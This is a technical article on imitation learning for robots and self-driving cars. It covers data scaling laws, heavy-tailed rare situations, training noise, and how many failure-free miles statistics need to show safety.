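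This conflicts with the Tool Hang result of Zhang and colleagues, whose expert also used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the smaller dataset there made compounding error worse. Another possibility is that keeping only the expert's successes, about 70% of its attempts, made the demonstrations look as if they depended on the past. Because the dispute remains open, a gain from chunking can't be treated as a measurement of compounding error.

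Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, directly tested whether plants absorb small errors during a chunk. In twelve simulated manipulation tasks, Goyal added an error of typical size to one command, kept the remaining commands the same, and tracked the deviation. Over 24 steps, the deviation clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of the states tested on any task and clearly grew in 3 to 31%, depending on the task. In the rest, it changed by less than a factor of two or too irregularly to classify. Over eight steps, it grew in 40 to 85% of states. The deviation grew mostly in the early steps and then levelled off, as it would in a temporary rise like the one in plant 1. Letting the controller react at every step often stopped the clear growth but rarely made the deviation shrink.

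Robot arms in these tasks are therefore less stable than the chunking guarantee requires, at least over about a second. The guarantee may still hold over longer times or with a weaker notion of stability, but chunking evidently helps even where it is doubtful that the arm is stable enough. Goyal, whose task-specific controllers had trained only on ordinary demonstrations, concludes that developers should explicitly train controllers to recover.

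### Where the demonstrations lie

The placement of demonstrations around the expert's path can matter more than their number. In the pair of plants above, no number of demonstrations with x₁ = 0 determines the weight a, but one small push to x₁ does, because the expert's response shows whether the right weight is −1.4 or 0.9. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the expert's closed loop is stable and the demonstrations spread smoothly over a region around the expert's path, the error of plain cloning with a smooth controller grows only in proportion to the horizon, even on a plant that is unstable without control.

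A minority of the demonstrations can supply the spread. On HalfCheetah, the share of noisy demonstrations made little difference once there were enough of them. This fits the theory's prediction that noise is needed only until the learner can stay near the expert's path. After that, more demonstrations of any kind reduce the remaining error.

Developers who cannot disturb a real machine have tried to create the missing data afterwards. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) lists methods that shift recorded states slightly and calculate a matching correction. It also proposes a method that learns how observations and commands vary together in the demonstrations and generates new pairs from that. This takes no extra time from the expert. But a method that draws only on the demonstrations cannot supply a response they never contained, such as the response to x₁ in the example. Calculating a correction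 requires some knowledge of how the plant reacts. Without that knowledge, someone has to let the plant stray, within limits from which the expert can still recover, and record what the expert does.

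## What larger datasets have bought in driving and robotics

The limits described so far come from theory and from plants simple enough to analyse. Nobody can calculate how much data is enough for a car with cameras or a robot with two arms, so developers measure it by training the same kind of controller on increasingly large datasets. They then fit a *scaling law*, a curve that relates performance to the amount of data, the size of the model or the computation used in training.

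### Fitting a curve

The simplest scaling law is a power law, E = βn^(−c), where E is the error, n is the amount of data, and β and c are fitted constants. Taking logarithms gives log E = log β − c·log n, so on logarithmic axes the points lie on a straight line with slope −c. If c is 0.3, doubling the data cuts the error by 19%, and halving the error takes ten times as much data. When the points bend away from the line, a team can add a constant, E = ε + βn^(−c), where ε is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data.

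Naumann, Gu and colleagues fitted such curves at the chipmaker NVIDIA in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). They trained a network on each of ten datasets, ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, with each larger dataset including the smaller ones. The network predicted the car's path over the next three seconds from a front camera image, the car's current motion and the next manoeuvre. The test drives came from different regions than the training drives, so the network could not score well by memorising roads.

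The four candidate curves were a power law, a power law with a floor, and two with extra terms that let the slope change as data grow. Each was fitted to the datasets of up to 512 hours, and the one that best predicted the error at 1,024 and 2,048 hours was kept. The power law with a floor predicted best overall and for lane keeping and lane changes, while one of the more flexible curves did so for turns.

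The chosen curves were still too optimistic, except for lane changes. When refitted on data up to 2,048 hours, the overall curve predicted that the network would need 4,793 hours to reach the error it actually reached with 8,192. The prediction was 2,789 hours for turns and 10,000 hours for lane changes.

Using all ten datasets, Naumann and colleagues estimated that cutting the error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of data, a 3% cut about 29,000 and a 5% cut about 273,000. The fitted curve levels off only about 7% below the error at 8,192 hours, but that limit depends on the network as well as the task. A network with a larger image encoder needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the error the smaller network reached with 8,192.

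### Recorded-data gains and closed-loop gains

All these errors come from recorded-data tests. Naumann and colleagues also had their networks drive in a simulator, in two motorway scenarios with little traffic where the main task was to stay in lane. They measured the mean distance between failures, counting a failure when the car left the drivable area. This distance grew with the training data up to 256 hours and then levelled off at about 1 km, although the recorded-data error kept falling, by about another sixth between 256 and 8,192 hours according to the fitted curve.

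One kilometre is very little for such a simple task. The difference between the simulator's images and real ones may be part of the problem, but varying the training images to reduce this difference did not help, and neither did a larger planning module. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to distribution shift and suggest adding examples of recovery from near-failures.

The robotaxi company Waymo had a more encouraging result. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of human driving. Their network takes in lanes, traffic lights and the recent movements of road users, but no images, and predicts how eight of those road users will move. They trained 84 versions, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, at seven levels of computation. The prediction error fell roughly as a power law in computation, and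 adding a constant for a minimum error improved the fit.

For a given amount of computation C, the ideal model size grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the ideal number of training examples in proportion to C^0.44. With ten times the computation, the model should therefore be about 4.3 times as large and be trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

For the closed-loop test, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained the networks to follow a route and ran them in 30-second simulated scenarios. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures declined as computation grew, again following a power law with a floor.

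Gains measured on recorded data carried over to closed-loop tests at Waymo, but at NVIDIA they did so only up to 256 hours of training data. The experiments differ in too many ways to show why. Waymo's network received the same kind of input in simulation as in training, and it chose among 128 sampled plans ten times a second. Waymo also enlarged the network as it added data. NVIDIA's network was tested on unfamiliar images and predicted a single path using input from a single moment.

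Waymo's failure count combines collisions with driving that is too hesitant or too assertive, so it doesn't show how much collisions alone declined. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of computation is too narrow to establish a power law for the driving metrics. A parabola fitted their distance errors better than a power law did.

### Where imitation levelled off

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation learning and reinforcement learning on nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset. The table shows the controllers' simulator results on scenes they had not trained on, averaged over three training runs.

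| Controller | Training scenes | Left the road | Hit a vehicle | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 100 | 35.2% | 18.3% | 30.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 10,000 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 61.5% |
| Behaviour cloning | 20,000 | 7.7% | 6.0% | 70.9% |
| Behaviour cloning | 80,000 | 6.5% | 7.3% | 58.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 3.4% | 2.3% | 98.9% |

Imitation improved greatly with more data at first but showed no clear gain after about 20,000 scenes. The imitation network had 1.4 million parameters at every dataset size, and Waymo's results suggest that it should have grown with the data. But its size can't be the whole explanation, because the reinforcement-learning network was slightly smaller and did much better with fewer scenes. That network was trained in closed loop for a billion steps.

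Jeon and colleagues then examined what the networks had learned about other vehicles. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a network's internal activations, in this case where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. For the cloning network, the probes improved with more data up to about 10,000 scenes, mostly for simple motions such as driving straight. Larger datasets helped the network disregard distant vehicles more than they helped it identify which nearby vehicles were getting closer.

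In runs that ended in a collision, the signal for the area around the car became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. The reinforcement-learning network showed a similar pattern, though it crashed too rarely for a detailed comparison. Both kinds of controller also drove worse when the researchers removed all other vehicles, which should have made driving easier. The controllers had evidently learned to rely on traffic for something other than avoiding it. This effect shrank as the training data grew.

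To test whether predictions affect plans, Jeon and colleagues altered the activations that represented another vehicle's future position. The car's own planned path, which they also read with a probe, changed in 36 of 59 cases for cloning and 37 of 58 for reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that plans depend on predictions. Correcting a wrong prediction often produced a better plan, but only 16 of the cloning cases and 5 of the reinforcement learning cases were corrections, and the researchers examined the decoded plan instead of letting the car complete the drive. For both reasons, the experiment is weak evidence about how many crashes better predictions would prevent.

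### Variety and quantity in robot training

Driving logs grow with hours on the road, whereas a robotics team can choose whether to add more objects, places or demonstrations. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) compares these choices using more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 test runs on real robots. The two main tasks for the robot arm were pouring water and putting a computer mouse on its pad. The gap to a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of training places and objects.

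Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 16 places and four objects in each, scores levelled off at about 800 of the over 6,400 demonstrations collected. The study therefore recommends collecting about 50 demonstrations in each of many places, with one object per place. Controllers trained this way in 32 places succeeded in 85 to 92.5% of runs on four tasks, in new places and with new objects.

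More recent work also supports using varied data, but the benefit depends on what varies. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), increasing the number of training scenes for one object from 1 to 16 raised success in new scenes by 31 or 36.5 percentage points, depending on the training method. With new objects, both methods fell below the original controller's success rate, and only one recovered as scenes were added. Given eight training tasks, varying the scenes worked better than varying the objects for new scenes, but worse for new objects.

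*EgoVerse* (2026), which uses recordings of people doing tasks by hand, found that adding variety in scenes reduced prediction error on recordings from other laboratories more reliably than adding other kinds of variety. Variety among the people giving demonstrations is less clearly useful. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that a wider range of tasks helped more than extra demonstrations per task, but that differences in how fast people moved could interfere with learning.

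Much larger datasets also help mainly in unfamiliar conditions. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) prepared a robot controller with amounts of first-person human video ranging from 100 to 50,000 hours. As the amount grew, success in unfamiliar scenes rose from 49.1 to 73.2%, while success in familiar conditions stayed between 87 and 89%.

Precise work is different, because the conditions may be familiar and the difficulty lies in the tolerance. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated arm to insert a peg into a hole with a clearance P of 4 to 10 mm. The number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate fitted

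log N = m/(P − c) + b

where m and b are constants and c is the tightest clearance that the system could ever achieve, about 2.35 mm here. As P approaches c, the data requirement explodes. According to the formula, going from 4 to 3 mm multiplies N by roughly the square of the factor for going from 10 to 4 mm.

Removing the camera on the arm's wrist raised c to 3.85 mm. Replacing a cautious expert, who made small corrections at the hole, with one who inserted the peg directly lowered c to 1.27 mm. This happened even though the direct expert failed more often and the team had to discard those failures. Better equipment and clearer demonstrations can therefore lower c, while more data cannot. The exact values of c are less certain, since 2.35 mm is well below the smallest clearance tested.

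### Extrapolating beyond the data

A scaling law is most useful if it predicts the results of training on a dataset nobody has collected yet. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, seem to offer an ideal basis for such predictions. They trained robot controllers on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video and found that the error in predicting hand movements fell linearly with the logarithm of the hours (R² = 0.9983, where 1 is a perfect fit). The robot's average task score rose from 0.30 to 0.71, with no sign of levelling off.

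Yet this line cannot continue forever. Zheng and colleagues' formula is L = 0.024 − 0.003·ln(D), where L is a squared error and so can't be negative. D has to be in thousands of hours, because in hours the formula would already give a negative error at 20,000. The line reaches zero at about 3 million hours, so the true curve must bend before that. They do not extrapolate beyond their data, and their five points cannot show where it bends.

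A curve can mislead just as badly even if it never predicts an impossible error. Suppose a team has measured a controller's failure rate with 16 to 8,192 hours of data and is considering two curves. One is 0.02 + n^(−0.35), which has a floor of 0.02. The other is 0.91·n^(−0.297), a power law with no floor.

| Hours of data n | 0.02 + n^(−0.35) | 0.91·n^(−0.297) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
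| 512 | 0.133 | 0.143 |
| 8,192 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 81,920 | 0.039 | 0.032 |
| 819,200 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| 8,192,000 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The two curves meet at both ends of the measured range and differ by no more than about 8% in between. In the experiment by Jeon and colleagues, the cloning controller's collision rate varied by more than that between training runs at most dataset sizes. At a thousand times the largest measured dataset, the curves differ by a factor of three. Under the power law, a team that needs a failure rate of 0.02 could reach it with about 380,000 hours of data. If the other curve is right, no amount of data would bring the rate that low.

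A better fit would not show whether the failure rate has a floor. If we take ten points exactly from the curve with the floor, one for each doubling of the data, a straight line fitted to them on logarithmic axes has an R² of 0.998. The floor makes up only 5% of the failure rate at 16 hours and about a third at 8,192, so a slightly shallower slope hides it almost completely. The difference becomes obvious only beyond the range of the data, where the curve with the floor flattens out and the straight line keeps falling.

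The 2024 manipulation study did not fit a floor because, according to a footnote, six points per curve were too few to justify one. Its power law predicts that a score of 0.99 on placing the mouse would take 1,191 pairs of places and objects, 37 times as many as in the experiment. The study did not test this prediction, which assumes there is no floor.

A fitted floor is not necessarily permanent. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect theirs may come from the limited dataset, overlapping training examples or the simplified description of the road that their network receives. Changing any of these could lower the floor.

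### What an average can hide

The floor of 0.02 in the example could arise because 2% of the test drives contain a situation in which the controller always fails, such as a particular kind of junction, while failures in all other drives follow a power law. Between 16 and 8,192 hours, the average failure rate then falls by 84%, although the controller has not improved in that situation. That situation accounts for one failure in twenty at the start and about one in three at the end.

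In the NVIDIA data, lane keeping made up 91.8% of the driving, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%, so the overall error mostly reflects lane keeping. With 8,192 hours of training data, the predicted position three seconds ahead was off by 0.91 metres on average, but by 1.54 metres in lane changes and 1.73 metres in turns. According to the fitted curves, increasing the data from 16 to 8,192 hours reduced the error by 42% for lane keeping but by only 32% for lane changes. In a comparison at 512 hours, adding two side cameras reduced the error in turns and lane changes by 4 to 5% but made almost no difference to lane keeping, so the overall average can hide this improvement.

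The clearest example is *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), in which the AgiBot Research Team tested robots on 100 tasks in unfamiliar surroundings after training on 300 to 30,000 hours of data. On the main robot, average success rose from 17.1% to 44.1%, and 19 of 20 groups of skills improved. The exception was working a zip, which failed in all 240 trials across two robots and four dataset sizes. Only 16.4 hours of the full dataset covered this skill.

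Across 19 of the skill groups, success with the full dataset was strongly correlated with the hours of training data for that skill (r = 0.80). This doesn't prove that more hours would improve success at the zip task, which also requires a precise pinch and two coordinated arms. Straightening objects, with 510 hours in the full dataset, also had a zero success rate after 300, 1,200 and 5,000 hours of training, but reached 30% after 30,000. A team that stopped at 5,000 hours could not have told from the success rates which of these two skills would improve with more data.

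## Why rare situations are learned slowly

A team whose robots fail at zips can collect more examples of zips. Developers of self-driving cars have to handle far more rare situations, most of which they don't know in advance. A fallen motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic or an aeroplane on the road may turn up only once in many millions of kilometres, but if there are enough such situations, a car will meet one of them fairly often. A distribution has a *heavy tail* when many different rare situations together have substantial probability.

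In a simple model, the frequency of the i-th most common situation is proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1. The tail gets heavier as β approaches 1. The thousand most common situations make up 99.94% of driving when β = 2, but only about 85% when β = 1.25.

### The best case

Suppose a learner masters each situation after seeing it once but fails in any situation it has not seen. A situation with frequency p is missing from the first n examples with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of failure on the next example is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all situations.

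Situations much more common than 1/n have almost certainly appeared, and those much rarer almost certainly have not. The border lies where i^(−β) is about 1/n, at a rank of about n^(1/β). All the situations beyond rank i have a total probability proportional to i^(−(β−1)), so the remaining error is of order

n^(−(β−1)/β)

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives this rate for a program that stores every labelled example and looks up the answer when the same item appears again. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data if β = 2 and 32 times as much if β = 1.25. After a million examples, the error is about 0.07% for β = 2 and 7% for β = 1.25.

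In this model, learning is slow under a heavy tail because new situations keep appearing, not because any single situation is hard to learn. If there were only m situations, all equally common, the error would fall exponentially, as e^(−n/m). The slower heavy-tail rate is a true limit only when the right response to an unseen situation can't be worked out from those already seen.

### Noise from common examples

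*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) argues that neural networks learn rare situations much more slowly than this. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua lead Mobileye, which sells driving systems and promotes its own alternative to simply collecting more data, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

The argument concerns *stochastic gradient descent*, a training method that adjusts the network slightly after each example or small batch. Over T steps, a rare situation with frequency p appears about pT times and pushes the relevant weight in the right direction each time. Common situations often have several acceptable responses, such as overtaking or staying behind, but each example shows only one, so it gives the network a random push even if the network already assigns every response its proper probability. These random pushes partly cancel,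 leaving noise of about √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The rare situation's total push, about pT, exceeds this noise only when T is at least about 1/(d·p²).

A situation ten times rarer then needs a hundred times as many steps. With this requirement, the earlier calculation gives half the exponent, (β−1)/(2β). The table shows how many times more data is needed at each rate.

| | Halve the error, best case | Halve the error, with noise | Cut the error to a tenth, best case | Cut the error to a tenth, with noise |
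|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 10,000 |
| β = 1.25 | 32 | 1,024 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derive the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on one example at a time. One common class makes up 90% of the examples, and its labels are random coin flips. The remaining examples belong to rare types whose frequencies follow a power law, and each type has a fixed label.

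Their companion post, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), calls this a rigorous proof, but the published appendix only estimates the sizes of signal and noise and doesn't follow the network through training. The appendix also describes an ideal network in which the hidden units for rare examples switch off on common examples. Units that are off aren't updated, so the noise should fade if training gets close to that network. Their conjecture that the problem is even worse in deep networks is untested.

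### A limit on information or on a training method

In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's construction, the data contain enough information to learn rare examples at the best-case rate, but stochastic gradient descent is slow to extract it. The rare examples have fixed labels and recur exactly, so Hutter's lookup program would learn each one at first sight, however random the common labels are. This contradicts their description of the obstacle as "information-theoretic", which would mean that no method could avoid it.

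Developers also rarely train large networks with plain gradient descent. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) compares it with Adam, a widely used method that adapts the step size for each weight. One test started with a standard set of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images per class, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, so that rare classes made up half the data. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, while Adam made progress on both the rare and the common ones.

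Plain gradient descent learns rare classes slowly partly because its step for a class shrinks in proportion to the class's frequency. Kunstner and colleagues found the slowdown even when every step used the whole dataset, which removes sampling randomness, so its cause differs from the one in the Mobileye argument. They measured how well the networks fitted their training data, not how well they performed on new examples. Still, a rate derived for plain gradient descent may not apply to the networks that developers train in practice.

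Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their theory with the "Chinchilla" scaling law for language models, and say its exponent for data is below 0.1. The published fits are all higher. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, give the original value as 0.2849 and, after correcting errors in the fit, estimate 0.3658. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, obtained 0.24 to 0.36 with the same formula on two other sets of training runs. Their preferred formula, in which model size and data interact, implies about 0.15 to 0.20.

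Cutting an error to a hundredth of its size takes 10²⁰ times as much data if the exponent is 0.1, but about ten million times as much if it is 0.2849. The language-model exponents describe only the part of the error above a fitted floor. An exponent alone cannot confirm the noise argument, because a value of 0.285 fits both the noisy rate with β = 2.3 and the best-case rate with β = 1.4.

### The curse of rarity

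Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that even without a heavy tail, a single kind of dangerous event is hard to learn if it is rare enough. This "curse of rarity", as they call it, gets worse as controllers improve. A car that fails once every 1,000 km gives its developers a thousand failures to learn from in a million kilometres, but only ten once they have made it a hundred times safer.

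Liu and Feng also prove a lower bound on the noise in training, assuming that ordinary data contribute nothing to the network's average adjustment and that individual adjustments are about as large for ordinary data as for dangerous events. If dangerous events have frequency p, an estimate of the right adjustment from all the data has at least 1/p times the variance of an estimate from the dangerous events alone. For events that make up a millionth of the data, that is a factor of a million.

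The 1/p² in the Mobileye argument arises because the useful part of the average adjustment is proportional to p, while the noise from ordinary examples doesn't shrink with p. Averaging the noise away therefore takes about 1/p² examples. Discarding the ordinary examples reduces the requirement to about 1/p, as in the best case, but developers must first recognise which events matter, which Liu and Feng consider difficult. They add that common objects in driving data often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods can handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one.

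### Driving, failing and fixing

Many developers test a car on the road, fix the cause of each failure and resume testing. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a set of slides by Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, explains why this cycle might stall. It compares two cars that both meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each once every 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, its developers have seen each kind about ten times and, with luck, have fixed them all. The second can meet 100,000 kinds, each once every 100 billion miles. After the same billion miles, its developers have seen only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

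The second case is extreme because every surprise is equally rare. If frequencies instead follow a power law and fixes always work, each tenfold increase in mileage would cut the rate of new surprises by 68% for β = 2 and by 37% for β = 1.25, so progress would slow but not stop. In a blog post from the same year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman concluded that cars must also detect when they meet a surprise and stay safe while uncertain.

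Koopman has since become more pessimistic. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) predicts that nobody will solve the training problem in the foreseeable future, and says that even an acceptable level of remaining risk is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. Robotaxi companies already rely on remote staff to help with unfamiliar situations. This works only if the car can detect when it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in such situations.

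Koopman also doubts that retraining always fixes a known failure, citing a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network maps camera images to driving, because it may be hard to find data that corrects a bad behavior. This is speculation from one case, but if some fixes fail, the rates above are too optimistic.

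### Finding and generating rare scenes

Developers can search the recordings of a large fleet for rare scenes and train on those more often. This *mining* counters the noise, but it can't find a situation that no car has recorded, so the best-case rate, measured in distance driven, still applies. Jeon and colleagues report that ONE-Drive, a 2024 driving study, found that adding rare scenes improved a controller more than adding randomly chosen ones did.

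In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave extra training to Alpamayo R1, a driving model from NVIDIA, and tested it in closed-loop simulations of rare events such as roadworks and unusual vehicles. Some of the added training scenes were recorded with several cameras. For others, a video generator produced the side views from a front-camera recording. The score in the table is the simulator's own measure of driving quality, and higher is better.

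| Extra training data | Average score | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random clips and real rare scenes | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random clips and rare scenes with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |

Rare scenes helped, and the generated views were nearly as useful as real ones, but random clips alone produced about four-fifths of the gain in score. The evidence on collisions is weaker than it appears because the percentages fit a total of about 18 cases, although the test set had 53 events. The final drop from 11.1% to zero may therefore represent only two collisions.

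The added scenes also had to match the test situations. When Liu and colleagues added generated views of rare scenes from a Waymo dataset, the score for uncommon vehicles rose from 0.717 to 0.765, but the score for complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699. They attribute the fall to a lack of Waymo scenes in which people or cones direct traffic.

Mobileye's alternative is a software agent called Meteor. It examines a failure, describes the kind of situation in words, such as a motorcyclist lying in the road, and then retrieves or generates many variations. If the controller fails on those too, they become training data. The aim is to reduce the average error in the worst situation the agent can describe, rather than the average error over all driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give no measured improvement from Meteor. Koopman expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations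 of familiar things but not to be enough.

### Carrying knowledge over between situations

Hutter's learner must see every situation separately, but people can often work out what to do in a new one. Many of Koopman's examples combine ordinary things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to let go and cross, then drive on. If a road worker is holding up a portable stop sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it. A controller that understood poles, signs and road workers might not need a separate example of each combination.

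*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) models data in which rules build each example from smaller parts. A learner that infers the rules can handle combinations it has never seen. Its error follows an S-shaped curve, staying high until about v·m^L examples and then dropping quickly, where v is the number of symbols, m the number of ways to expand each one and L the number of levels. If driving has this structure, a controller could improve faster than the best-case rate for separate situations.

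One way to acquire such knowledge is general pretraining on large collections of text and images from outside driving. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested this approach on scenes from a collection of 1,000 unusual recordings, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. Two conventional driving networks, UniAD and DMAD, planned paths that were off by an average of 10.9 and 10.0 metres. Alpamayo 2, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans, was off by 2.5 metres. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash, general-purpose models without driving-specific training, were off by 4.0 and 4.3 metres.

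The written reasoning may not be the cause of better driving in rare situations. AutoVLA, another driving model that reasons in words, had an average error of 22.1 metres. Across the reasoning models, the planned path contradicted at least one stated action in 50 to 97% of scenes, and Alpamayo 2 followed all its stated actions in only 14%. Scrambling the reasoning changed the plans only slightly. When the planned path and the stated action disagreed, the stated action was usually better, so these models seem to have learned more about rare situations than their driving shows. All these results come from tests on recorded data, so they don't measure how often the models would crash.

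### What is known about the tail on real roads

The argument over data needs depends heavily on β, but none of these works measured it for driving situations. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, measured something related. They trained a network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with the expected spread around the prediction. They then divided each actual deviation by that spread. The probability of a deviation larger than σ closely followed

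(1 + σ/a)^(−1/|k|)

where a and k are fitted constants. Across datasets of human and automated driving from three continents, the average R² was about 0.97. With a fixed at 5, |k| averaged about 0.21 for both kinds of driver, so the probability of very large deviations falls roughly as σ^(−4.8). Under a normal distribution it would fall far faster.

Simulated crash rates depend on the distribution chosen for deviations. With normally distributed deviations, simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. With the power law, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with about 2 in reality. Simulated automated vehicles had 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 in reality.

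Chen, Huang and colleagues also report that a normal distribution understates the frequency of deviations beyond five times the predicted spread by a factor of about 70,000. If they used the standard normal distribution, about 4% of all deviations were that large. If the predicted spread were correct, even a distribution with the heaviest possible tail could barely produce that many. The network probably underestimated the ordinary spread, which would explain part of the factor of 70,000.

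Their power law describes how far vehicles depart from expected accelerations, not how many kinds of situation exist, so its exponent can't be used as β. Hutter notes that the lookup model is mathematically the same as one biologists use to estimate the chance of discovering a new species, and a driving team could apply the biologists' method to its own logs. If 500 of 10,000 logged events belong to kinds that appear only once in the log, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 5%. Repeating the count as the log grows would show how fast that chance falls, which would give a rough estimate of β. The estimate would depend on how finely the team divides situations into kinds, since treating all roadworks as one kind makes the tail look lighter than treating every layout of cones as its own kind.

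## What failure-free operation can prove

A team can't list every rare situation its cars will meet, but it can let the cars drive and count the failures. Rare situations affect the count in proportion to how often they occur, so the team doesn't need to know how heavy the tail of rare situations is. This works well for minor crashes. Deaths are so rare, even with human drivers, that measuring their rate takes hundreds of millions of miles, and the result applies only to the software and conditions tested.

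### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

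By the statistical rule of three, the upper limit on the probability of failure per trial is 0.3% after 1,000 trials without a failure. The true probability may be far lower, but if it were higher than 0.3%, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials.

For road deaths, each mile can count as a trial. The United States had an estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). To bring the upper limit down to this average, a fleet has to drive 3/(1.10 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 273 million miles, without a death.

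A single death raises the requirement to 431 million miles. If the expected number of deaths is m, the chance of at most one is e^(−m)(1 + m), which drops to 5% when m is 4.74, compared with 3 for zero deaths. The table gives the mileage for other counts.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to match the 2025 US average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |
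| 10 | 1.54 billion |

The team should choose the length of the test in advance. If it plans for 272 million miles and extends the test to 431 million only if someone dies, a car exactly as dangerous as the average has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

A car that is safer than average can easily fail such a test. A car with half the average death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the average rate has a 74% chance. An average car can easily look safe in a shorter test, because it has a one-in-three chance of driving 100 million miles without a death.

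The number of miles required also depends on the benchmark. NHTSA estimates that in 2025 there were 1.59 deaths per 100 million miles in New Mexico and 0.57 in Massachusetts. Showing that a system matches New Mexico's rate would take 188 million miles without a death, while Massachusetts's rate would take 526 million. Human driving has also become safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a national rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million miles.

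### Independent trials, the same software and the same conditions

The rule assumes that one mile's outcome doesn't affect the chance of failure in the next. Cars in a fleet run the same software and drive through the same weather, so their failures can cluster. Suppose a fleet covers 272 million miles but sees only five icy days. If a software fault would make some car crash on any day that was icy enough, those days count as five trials, however many cars were out. After five icy days without a crash, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a crash on the next icy day is 45%.

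The rule also assumes that the software stays the same. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo had widely deployed a new release in mid-September and replaced it in the first half of November, so the cars drove roughly 16 million miles in between. Even with no deaths, those miles would only show that the death rate was below about 19 per 100 million miles, which is 17 times the national average.

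A developer can also count miles driven before an update if it has good evidence that the update made nothing worse. *ContinualDrive* showed that a lower error on recorded data is not enough. Waymo's September 2025 release introduced a fault around school buses, although its driverless cars had covered more than 100 million miles by July.

Driving conditions change in a new city. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of its crash comparisons that September because its cars had driven too few miles there. By June 2026, they had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that caused a serious injury or death. By the rule of three, the rate of such crashes could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the area's human benchmark of 0.22. The Atlanta record therefore doesn't yet show that the cars are safer than human drivers there.

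Conditions can also change within a city. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a recall Waymo filed in May 2026 because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. Waymo filed another the following month over construction zones on freeways. It had restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, and resumed it on 25 June after an update, according to NHTSA's recall report. Millions of miles on dry city streets are weak evidence of how the cars handle either hazard.

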